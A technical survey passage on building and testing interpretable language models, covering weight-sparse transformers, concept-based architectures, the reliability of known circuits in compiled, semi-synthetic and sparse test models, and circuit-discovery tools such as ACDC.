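The weight-sparse transformer of Gao and colleagues is the main technical attempt to make a language model's own parts readable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the approach as training networks with many more neurons than usual, but only a few dozen connections per neuron instead of thousands. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the stream's vector). Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training favours representing it in one or a few.

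The models resemble GPT-2 and learn from up to 35 billion tokens of Python code, which versions of GPT-4 wrote. Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW, a standard optimiser, updates every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the training program keeps the weights furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, only two of which can be nonzero, and they are currently 0.50, −0.04, 0 and 0. If the optimiser changes them to 0.51, −0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, the program keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.51 and 0.03, and sets the others to zero. The third connection has replaced the second, so the network can keep changing which connections it has as well as how strong they are.

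Training starts with a dense network. The number of nonzero weights then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. The learning rate includes a factor of $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights, because sparser networks needed larger updates. Gao and colleagues also try to keep at least four nonzero weights per neuron in each matrix, so that fewer neurons stop responding to any input.

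One component is deliberately dense. It is a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. A person can understand this table without any analysis, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues got both smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which allows more possible arrangements of the connections during training. They have not managed to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes that as a challenge.

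### Pruning the model down to one task

Even a sparse model has too many connections for a person to read. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code, and looked for the part of the model that performs each one. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to continue with `.add` if a variable holds a set, or `+=` if it holds a string.

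The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than the whole attention heads and MLPs used as nodes in most earlier work. Each node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each edge is one nonzero weight. The smallest possible MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one residual channel and writes to one, has three nodes and two edges. By comparison, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of the OpenAI team, notes that the original IOI circuit has over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and leaves the MLPs unexplained.

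To find a circuit, the pruning algorithm learns an on/off switch for every node. Node $i$ has a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and the switch $m_i$ is 1 if $\tau_i$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The node's activation $x_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i\, x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\mu_i$$

where $\mu_i$ is the node's average activation over the pretraining data. A node that is on works normally, and a node that is off always outputs its average. The model's weights stay fixed while the algorithm adjusts the switches to minimise

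$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term is the error on the task, the second counts the nodes that are still on, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Gradient descent can't adjust a switch directly, because a tiny change in $\tau_i$ usually changes nothing. The algorithm therefore calculates gradients as if each switch were a smooth S-shaped curve, while still using the real switch to run the model. It then searches for the smallest number of nodes that achieves a target loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The results depend heavily on settings such as $\lambda$, so Gao and colleagues ran the procedure 256 times for each model and task, using an automatic search to choose the settings.

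The same switches apply to every prompt and every token, so the circuit has to work for the whole task. Averaging over all the pretraining data also makes the test harder than averaging over the task's own prompts would.

Gao and colleagues had tried patching in activations from a paired prompt instead. This gave good scores more easily but could miss part of the mechanism. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would leave that name in place and the circuit could omit the components that copy it.

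Gao and colleagues then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted its pretraining text about equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges at every target loss they chose. Some of this gap arises because each nonzero weight counts as an edge, and almost every possible connection in a dense model has a nonzero weight. But a person would also have to trace those connections. When they ablated only the circuit, the rest of the model did badly on the task. By this test, the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient, though there are stricter tests of faithfulness than mean ablation.

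### How one model closes a quotation mark

The clearest example is the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the model has read `print("hello` and must choose between `")` and `')`. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, either `("` or `('`.

1. The embedding of the opening token writes to the residual stream, using different channels for single and double quotation marks.
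2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read those channels. One acts as a quote detector and is positive for both kinds. The other records the type, and is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to decide where to attend. The last token in the string sends out the same positive query whatever it is, so the head finds the opening token and ignores the words in between.
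4. The head copies the type from the opening token to the last token. A positive value raises the score of `")`, and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

In RASP terms, the head selects the token that opened the string and aggregates its quote type. Unlike the hand-written program in a Tracr model, this one came from training on code, and the researchers read it from the weights.

The two neurons and the attention head's channels connect to the rest of the network through 41 edges, 9 of which the circuit uses. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following the connections, without first choosing a task or running the pruning algorithm. This would bring the model much closer to being readable without a separate tool. For now, weight-sparse training mostly makes such a tool's work easier.

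The circuit for counting brackets would be harder to find that way. It decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for "this token is an opening bracket" over all the tokens so far, the same calculation `frac_prevs` performs for the letter x. The average tends to be higher inside a nested list. A second head raises the score of the double bracket only when the average is above a certain level. Gao and colleagues understood the circuit well enough to predict inputs on which the model would fail.

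A simplified version of the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the six channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the simplified version leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task.

Gao and colleagues also analysed by hand a circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. After the line `current = set()`, one attention head copies the name `current` into the position of `set()`. When the name appears later, a second head uses it to find that position and retrieve the type. The researchers describe this computation as only partly interpretable.

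Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, including the time spent removing by hand some unimportant nodes that the algorithm had left in. The researchers picked these tasks because they looked simple, so the other 17 circuits are probably harder to understand. For more complex tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models.

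### What the OpenAI researchers hope to build

Gao and colleagues call it infeasible to train interpretable frontier models (the most capable models of their time) from scratch with this method. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues mainly hope to scale the method up to a fully interpretable model of moderate size. Their target is the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and they think understanding even such a model could greatly help in developing "a theory of cognition in general". This depends on whether transformers of all sizes, sparse or dense, learn some of the same small circuits. If they do, a readable model would show researchers what to look for in a frontier model. Gao and colleagues present shared circuits as plausible but have only preliminary evidence for them.

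OpenAI's second, narrower plan is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. The sparse model would cover only a limited but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. OpenAI therefore describes sparse training as a complement to analysing dense networks after training.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that a method for building interpretable models may be worth developing even if it cannot scale to frontier models. Studying a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first and smallest GPT model, would teach researchers a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Better methods could exploit patterns revealed by the earlier, less efficient method.

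According to one reply to the essay, full understanding of a capable model is probably impossible because the model absorbs more detail about the world than anyone could hold in mind. Answering a single question about the model with certainty is no easier, because one would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes the answer wrong. Gao and colleagues similarly concede in their paper that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

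### Who wants interpretable models at the frontier

Sparse weights are only one way to make a model interpretable by design. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the approaches by five design principles, including sparsity, dividing the model into explicit modules, and aligning its internal representations with human concepts. Guide Labs takes the concept-based approach and wants to use it to build large, competitive models.

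Julius Adebayo, the company's co-founder and chief executive, gives its reasons in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024). He argues that the way developers build AI systems makes them more opaque as they become more capable. He thinks reverse engineering has produced plausible explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. The company sells an alternative, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a similar complaint about reliability led other researchers to build test models.

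The company's language model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Its developers built an automatic system that labels training text with more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics such as sports to matters of style such as sarcasm. Just before the model scores the possible next tokens, its activations pass through a layer that represents these concepts. The score of each token is then a sum:

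$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the logit of token $y$, $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part the named concepts don't account for. Suppose the logit of "goal" is 5, made up of 3 from a football concept, 1 from a news-report concept and 1 left over. Removing the football concept's contribution at this layer lowers the logit to exactly 2. An SAE doesn't guarantee this, because the model doesn't use the SAE's latents to compute its answer.

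Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable:

- The parts that an explanation refers to must belong to the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation must predict what happens when someone changes those parts.
- Training must have prepared the model for such changes.
- The human-readable labels must be accurate.
- The labelled parts must account for a large enough share of the output, and the developers must report the rest.

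A sum like the one above satisfies the first two by construction. Accurate labels are harder to ensure. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its calculated effect on the output would be exact, but its label would be misleading.

The guarantee also covers only how concepts lead to the next token, not how the transformer beneath the concept layer computes which concepts are present. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Gao and colleagues try to explain every step of a computation but can do so only for simple behaviours in small models, whereas Guide Labs explains mainly the last step, in a much larger model.

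The case for using this design in frontier models rests on control and performance. Because the model computes its output from the concepts, a user can correct it by turning a concept up or down, without retraining. Madsen and colleagues also report that the loss in performance is small and does not grow as models get larger. If that holds for the largest models, developers would have much less reason to accept opaque ones.

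In *on optimism for interpretability*, the interpretability company Goodfire rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and expects that people can engineer frontier systems they understand. But its *intentional design* emphasizes using interpretability to steer training rather than restricting the architecture. This approach depends on tools that work on ordinary networks, so testing those tools becomes more important.

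### Using readable models to develop tools

The two strategies overlap in practice, because a model that is easier to read is also a good place to develop and compare tools. Weight-sparse models have the advantage over compiled and semi-synthetic ones that they learn their own circuits from realistic data, but they come with no known program to check a tool's results against. Researchers have to work out the circuits by pruning and inspection, which can produce errors.

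Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used two weight-sparse models to develop a method for explaining single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe what those places had in common. For one weight, the places were near words such as "called" and "shouted".

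They then tested the description by restoring the weight only where the description applied and keeping it at zero everywhere else. The description passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and if restoring the weight only where the description did not apply recovered no more than 25%. They excluded descriptions that applied to more than half of the text, since those could pass just by being broad.

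On new text, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed. In a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Weight sparsity therefore seems to make individual weights much easier to explain, but most of the nonzero weights in these sparse models still have no short description that works. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply the method to dense frontier models once someone finds a way to break their weights into interpretable parts.

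*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses weight-sparse models to study how conclusions about circuits depend on the methods used to extract and compare them. The researchers trained models at five levels of sparsity, with three random starting points. They chose sparse models partly because smaller circuits make repeated comparisons practical.

Models with sparse activations can also be both interpretable by design and useful for testing interpretability tools. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. To make it interpretable, they allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. The output of each layer is then a sum of at most eight vectors, and researchers can look up each one in the weights. They used the model's neurons as ground truth to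 compare SAEs with another feature-finding tool, and they also see the model as a step towards larger interpretable language models.

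## How certain the ground truth is

When a tool's answer disagrees with the known circuit of a test model, either could be wrong. How far we can trust the known circuit depends on where it came from. A compiler writes the circuit straight into the weights, while strict training only pushes a network towards it. In a weight-sparse model, a pruning algorithm finds the circuit, and that algorithm is itself an interpretability tool that can make mistakes.

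### Compiled models before and after compression

The ground truth for an ordinary Tracr model is nearly certain. Some parts of the model, such as the MLPs that handle numbers, only approximate the program, but Tracr fits each approximation around the values that can occur. The ground truth becomes less certain when researchers try to make compiled models more realistic.

Lindner and colleagues did this by compressing the residual stream, so that variables with dimensions of their own would have to share. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix $W$, through which every layer reads from and writes to a smaller stream. Training minimised

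$$\mathcal{L} = \text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the compiled model's output, $h_i(x)$ is the output of its layer $i$, and the hats mark the compressed model's versions. The second term penalises any layer whose output differs from the compiled model's, even if the final answer is right.

The `frac_prevs` model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. At 8 dimensions, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` still had mostly dedicated dimensions. Training had discarded the inputs the program doesn't need, such as whether a token is "a", and represented the position variables in overlapping directions.

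Compression was less faithful for the program that sorts a list of numbers. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's target position. When the model sorts 3, 5, 4, 2, the 5 belongs in position 3, counting from 0. The compiled model records this with one dimension per position, as (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), while the compressed model seems to use a single dimension whose value stands for 3.

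Both encodings contain the same information, but a tool that correctly reported one direction for this variable would lose marks against an answer key that lists six. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback, because the compiler's labels are no longer exact ground truth for the compressed model. They also mention rotating the residual stream, a milder change that makes compiled models harder to read because variables no longer line up with single dimensions. A rotation can be undone exactly, so the answer key would remain usable, but the model still wouldn't have superposition.

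### InterpBench under different ablations

Strict training uses only interchange interventions, so Gupta and colleagues also tested the InterpBench models with other interventions. In each of the 16 main models, they replaced one component at a time with its average or with zeros and counted how often the output changed. For numerical outputs, they counted only changes of 0.05 or more.

Mean ablation agreed with the interchange interventions, but zero ablation did not. The table gives the largest share of outputs changed by ablating a single component outside the circuit.

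| Model's task | Interchange | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens so far that are "x" (`frac_prevs`) | 9% | 9% | 43% |
| Fraction of opening brackets minus fraction of closing brackets | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Counting words by length | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Detecting spam keywords | 0% | 0% | 10% |

In eight of the other models, zeroing components outside the circuit changed nothing. The bracket model was by far the worst, with half of the components outside its circuit changing at least 75% of the outputs when zeroed. In the spam model, zeroing the component that belongs to the circuit changed no outputs, but swapping in its value from another input changed all of them. A tool that relied on zero ablation would therefore keep the wrong component.

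Gupta and colleagues offer two interpretations. The first is that the InterpBench circuits are not entirely correct, because if the bracket model stops working without a component, that component is arguably part of how it computes the answer. The second is that zero ablation is unreliable, as many researchers already believe. Strict training lets components outside the circuit contribute constants, and zeroing may have removed those constants, much as it did with the near-constant neurons in Yavuz's capital-cities test.

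The second reading fits most of the data. Most of the outside components with large effects had small, steady activations, so they probably act like a fixed offset that the rest of the network was trained to work with. Whether such an offset belongs in the circuit depends partly on how "circuit" is defined. But Gupta and colleagues could not explain some cases, including the last MLP of the word-counting model.

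Another result is harder to attribute to zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues also ran the usual test of faithfulness, replacing all the components outside the circuit with their averages at once. The 14 models that choose between categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. The bracket model fell to 53% and the `frac_prevs` model to 0%. Only 29% of the `frac_prevs` model's outputs were even within 0.1 of the right value, on a task where every answer lies between 0 and 1.

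If the components outside the circuit contributed only constants, replacing them with their averages should have changed almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating so many components together pushes the network's activations outside their normal range, and they expect the same problem in realistic models. Alternatively, unused components may compensate for one another, a weakness Anders and Garriga-Alonso noticed in the version of strict training used for these 16 models. Either the ground truth for `frac_prevs` is incomplete, or the standard faithfulness test rejects a correct circuit.

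The InterpBench key also does not specify what happens inside an attention head. One part of a head determines where it attends and another determines what it copies, and the training allows the network to carry out a step with either part or both. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a whole head as found if a tool finds any part of it. These models cannot be used to check whether a tool has identified the right part of a head.

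### Circuits that pruning may have created

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues with new weight-sparse models trained on simple stories, and much of the original result held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but when the researcher compared them with the intact models, several described computations the intact models do not perform.

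One test used a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the real task, the model continues a phrase like "when Leo ran home," with "he", or with "she" after a female name. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which nothing in the training stories would teach. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these answers right. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so a circuit's size is some evidence of whether the behaviour is real. But 30 nodes is few enough that someone could easily mistake the circuit for a genuine mechanism.

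Pruning could also leave out an important step. In the intact model, one attention head attends from the end of the phrase to the name and copies its gender. In a circuit for the real pronoun task, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked without finding the name, because pruning had kept only channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Averaging those channels over all the tokens was enough to recover the name's gender. The head could not have worked this way in the intact model, where it also carries other channels.

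Some nodes changed their role between the pruned circuit and the intact model. In one pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from other sentences, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Another node was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the intact model. If we labelled such nodes by their behaviour in the pruned circuit, the labels would be wrong for the intact model, which is the one we wanted to understand.

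The last test asked whether circuits generalise as the model does. It used a simplified version of indirect object identification, with prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him" because it refers to the first name. Every prompt used for pruning contained one male and one female name. Two rules therefore gave the right answer:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name;
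- choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

Prompts with two names of the same gender distinguish these rules, because the second rule always fails on them. The intact model was right on 89% of the mixed prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the 77 produced circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so these circuits used the second rule. Someone who ran the pruning only once could have found either rule.

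### How layer normalisation helps a small circuit cheat

Layer normalisation may explain part of this, because it rescales the residual stream before the model reads it. Suppose ten nodes in the intact model each add 1 towards the right answer, and layer normalisation divides the stream by 50. The signal that reaches the output is 10/50 = 0.2. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes, the stream is much smaller without everything else, so layer normalisation might divide it by only 2. The signal is then 1/2 = 0.5, so the one remaining node appears to have a larger effect than all ten had in the intact model.

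The researcher tried to prevent this by freezing the scales, so that the pruned model divides by the same numbers as the intact model on each input. In the example, the single node's signal would fall to 1/50 = 0.02, and pruning would have to keep more nodes. Freezing made circuits much larger at the same loss, but not reliably more faithful. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models and worse in the smaller one. This difference may come from luck in the choice of pruning settings.

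A commenter on the replication, who works on splitting models' weights into simpler parts, had seen similar problems and proposed a different remedy, which is to remove a random half of the excluded nodes instead of all of them. When pruning removes all the excluded nodes together, it can exclude nodes that the model uses but whose effects cancel. Suppose one node raises the right answer's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant. Removing a random half of the excluded nodes will often remove only one of the two, which changes the score.

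A harsher version uses an adversarial algorithm that searches for the set of excluded nodes whose removal does the most damage. The algorithm has to choose one set for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise in each input and break even a correct circuit. The commenter thought these methods would also make freezing layer normalisation unnecessary. Random removal is close to the change that Anders and Garriga-Alonso made to strict training.

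These findings may not fully apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Their pruning replaced excluded nodes with averages, while the replication used zeros because they gave smaller circuits. The researcher who ran the replication later thought averages might have been more faithful, though using them produced circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues also used their bracket-counting circuit to predict inputs on which the intact model would fail, which probably would not have worked if the circuit had implemented the wrong rule.

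The researcher blames the pruning algorithm for the problems and does not treat them as evidence against sparse training. That is fair, but the problems still matter for anyone using weight-sparse models as test cases, because the circuit that pruning finds is a hypothesis about the model. If another tool disagrees with that circuit, we can't yet assume the other tool is wrong.

### Reading single weights without pruning

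Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested descriptions of single weights, which provides evidence about weight-sparse models that does not depend on pruning. Their method removes only one weight at a time, so it cannot create a new mechanism from the remaining weights, as pruning can. They also tested the descriptions on text like the model's training data instead of prompts for one task, so a weight's description has to hold wherever the weight has an effect.

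Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled weights from the MLP layers of four models, including a sparse model and a dense one from the replication. For each weight, a language model wrote about 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". They kept the description that scored best on the text it was written from, then scored it on new text. Finally, they scored it on ten separate samples of new text, where its average had to exceed the threshold reliably. The table shows how many weights passed at each stage.

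| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the work, gives the middle column's figures, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Stricter tests produce lower rates but a proportionally wider gap between sparse and dense models. The scores of the sparse models' weights also depended less on the choice of text, with about 85–90% of the variation between weights persisting across samples, compared with 47% in Pythia. Using a different language model to write the descriptions could shift the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed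 the same.

Some of the results support a circuit for closing quotation marks that Gao and colleagues had found by pruning. One weight in this circuit lowers the chance of a closing mark while the string is still open. Descriptions of the weight based only on the current token scored −0.98 at best, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but those that used context from up to eight tokens back reached 0.83. So the weight does something related to open strings in the intact model on ordinary code, not just in the pruned circuit.

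The method shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes or how it combines with other weights. Most descriptions refer to a single token or its neighbours. A weight that tracks something more abstract, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, would fail the test even if it were easy for a human to describe. The results suggest that weight-sparse models contain real, readable structure, but they do not provide a complete circuit for testing other tools.

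### A toy model that did not work as expected

We can know exactly what task a small network was trained on and still be wrong about how it performs that task. The compressed computation model, a toy model from 2025, takes 100 inputs, each usually zero, and should output $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ for each input $x$. It has only 50 neurons, yet it appeared to compute all 100 ReLU functions. Researchers call this computation in superposition, where a network computes more functions than it has neurons by relying on few inputs being active at once.

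The evidence was that the model did better than a network that uses its 50 neurons to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50. When an input is active, it is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so the expected squared error on an ignored function is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\text{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.167$$

Half of the functions have this error and half have none, so the average is about 0.083. The trained model's error was lower, so it seemed to be computing more than 50 functions.

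Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The model passes its inputs through a fixed random matrix $W_E$ and back again. The directions in this matrix are not quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for other inputs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that training the model is equivalent to training a simpler network, without the random matrix, to produce

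$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^{\top} W_E$$

The network therefore has to both compute the ReLU functions and correct the leaks that the matrix $M$ describes. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the model no longer beat the 0.083 baseline on inputs that were rarely active. When they replaced $M$ with random matrices, the advantage over the baseline grew with the size of the entries, up to a point. A network trained with $M$ and then trained further without it went straight back to the baseline, so its advantage had apparently come from correcting the leaks.

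Stefan Heimersheim helped create the model and is also an author of the critique. The mechanism is still only partly understood. Bhagat and colleagues built a solution by hand from $M$ alone, and it beat the baseline but not the trained model. A tool that didn't find 100 separate ReLU functions in this model might have been wrongly judged a failure.

### Whether there is one correct circuit to find

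Chen and colleagues object to the idea of scoring tools against a known circuit. They argue that benchmarks such as Tracr and InterpBench rest on the assumption that a behaviour has a single correct mechanism. After finding two almost separate IOI circuits in GPT-2, they went on to find 20, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. One circuit had just three edges, and they could remove any one of these and still find another good circuit, so no edge was essential.

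Some of the 20 circuits may be artifacts of the search, because a similar search found a circuit for the nonsense pronoun task.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that different circuits can also be partial views of the same computation. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that only involves copying repeated text. They varied how common the copied tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits contained different edges, but edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough to achieve at least 99% of their performance.

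To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained six small transformers that switch between two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory. Ablations had already shown that the two rules used different components, and the method separated the two rules. The researchers also found that a common way of scoring circuits, which keeps all the outgoing edges of every selected component, can overstate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, so most of a circuit's measured accuracy may come from edges outside it.

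Some redundancy does seem to be real. In a second experiment, Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one with the intermediate step "Simba" and the answer "Scar". Yavuz recorded the values of 12 selected neurons when the model was asked only about the first step, then copied them into its run on the full question. This usually made the model answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened mostly when the model was less sure of its answer. Because the search was exhaustive, this redundancy can't be explained by an optimiser missing simpler options. But the search shows only which neurons can change an answer, not which ones normally produce it.

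Chen and colleagues' objection is weak for compiled models, because the components outside the circuit have only zero weights and so cannot contain a second circuit. The objection is stronger for semi-synthetic models, whose circuits are accepted as ground truth because they pass interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues found that this test can accept several explanations of the same network. They tried two different algorithms on their small XOR network, and both matched it perfectly, with 159 ways to assign the algorithms' steps to neurons.

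The number of matches grew quickly with the size of the network. A typical network had 8 matches with two neurons in each hidden layer and about 3,700 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. So although Geiger and colleagues proved that a network with zero loss on these interventions implements the program, the program may not be the only correct description of the network.

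Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations should also have to account for the parts of the network they leave out. Strict training already partly meets this requirement. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer competing explanations when a network had to learn several tasks at once, up to about four. This finding is another reason to build test models that perform several tasks, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to do.

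### Certainty against realism

The models with the most certain circuits are generally the least realistic.

| Model | What we know about the circuit | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Exact | Mostly zero weights and no superposition |
| Compiled, then compressed | Which component does what, but perhaps not how it encodes the result | Some superposition, but hand-designed layers |
| Semi-synthetic | Which heads and MLPs matter, with doubts under zero or joint ablation | Realistic weights, but usually one small task |
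| Weight-sparse | A hypothesis from pruning and inspection | Learns its own circuits from code or stories |
| Dense, with a circuit mapped by hand | A hypothesis with known gaps | An ordinary language model |

The last row matters because researchers have often treated the hand-mapped IOI circuit in GPT-2 as ground truth. Gupta and colleagues tested the circuit with interchange interventions and found that some components outside it had larger effects than some inside it. Intervening on the first MLP, which the original researchers did not study, changed 99.9% of the outputs.

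Semi-synthetic models currently seem the best compromise for testing circuit discovery, as long as the test scores whole heads and MLPs and does not rely on zero ablation. Their builders could make the answer keys more trustworthy by disturbing random groups of components outside the circuit in every finished model and withdrawing any model that fails this check. For weight-sparse models, a pruned circuit would be more convincing if it appeared in repeated runs and correctly predicted the intact model's answers on new kinds of prompts.

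A newer method could help check whether a trained model still uses the algorithm it was meant to learn. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an algorithm without specifying it. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then measure how closely models resemble each other by how easily a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's. If models A and B use the same algorithm, a variant of A should resemble B about as often as it resembles another variant of A, and the score is close to 1. If A's variants always resemble each other more than they resemble B, the score is 0.

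To calibrate the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. They made 100 semi-synthetic models from each program. Pairs of models from the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01.

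This is mildly reassuring about semi-synthetic models, because training evidently preserved something specific to each program. But Sun and Toneva made the models with the InterpBench technique and assumed each had kept its program, so the result is not independent proof. A stricter check would be to compare each semi-synthetic model directly with the compiled model it was trained to follow.

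## What known circuits have shown about circuit-discovery tools

Researchers have used models with known circuits mainly to compare circuit-discovery tools. These comparisons have found differences between tools that looked about equally good on circuits mapped by hand, though the ranking of the best tools still depends on how researchers compute the score.

The main tools all take clean prompts, which bring out the behaviour, and a corrupted version of each, such as the same sentence with different names. They ablate an edge by replacing what the sending component passes to the receiving component with what it would have passed on the corrupted prompt, leaving the other edges unchanged. The tools differ in how they identify which edges matter.

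### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to automate experiments that circuit researchers had been doing by hand. It works backwards from the model's output:

1. Start with the whole graph as the circuit.
2. Go to the node nearest the output and take one of the edges that enter it.
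3. Ablate that edge, along with every edge already removed, and measure how far the output has moved from the intact model's output.
4. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other edges, then for the next node, until every node has had its turn.

The usual distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If $G$ is the intact model, $H$ the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

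$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.12, the increase is only 0.02, so the tool removes that edge. If removing the next edge would raise the divergence from 0.12 to 0.30, the increase is 0.18, so the tool keeps it.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

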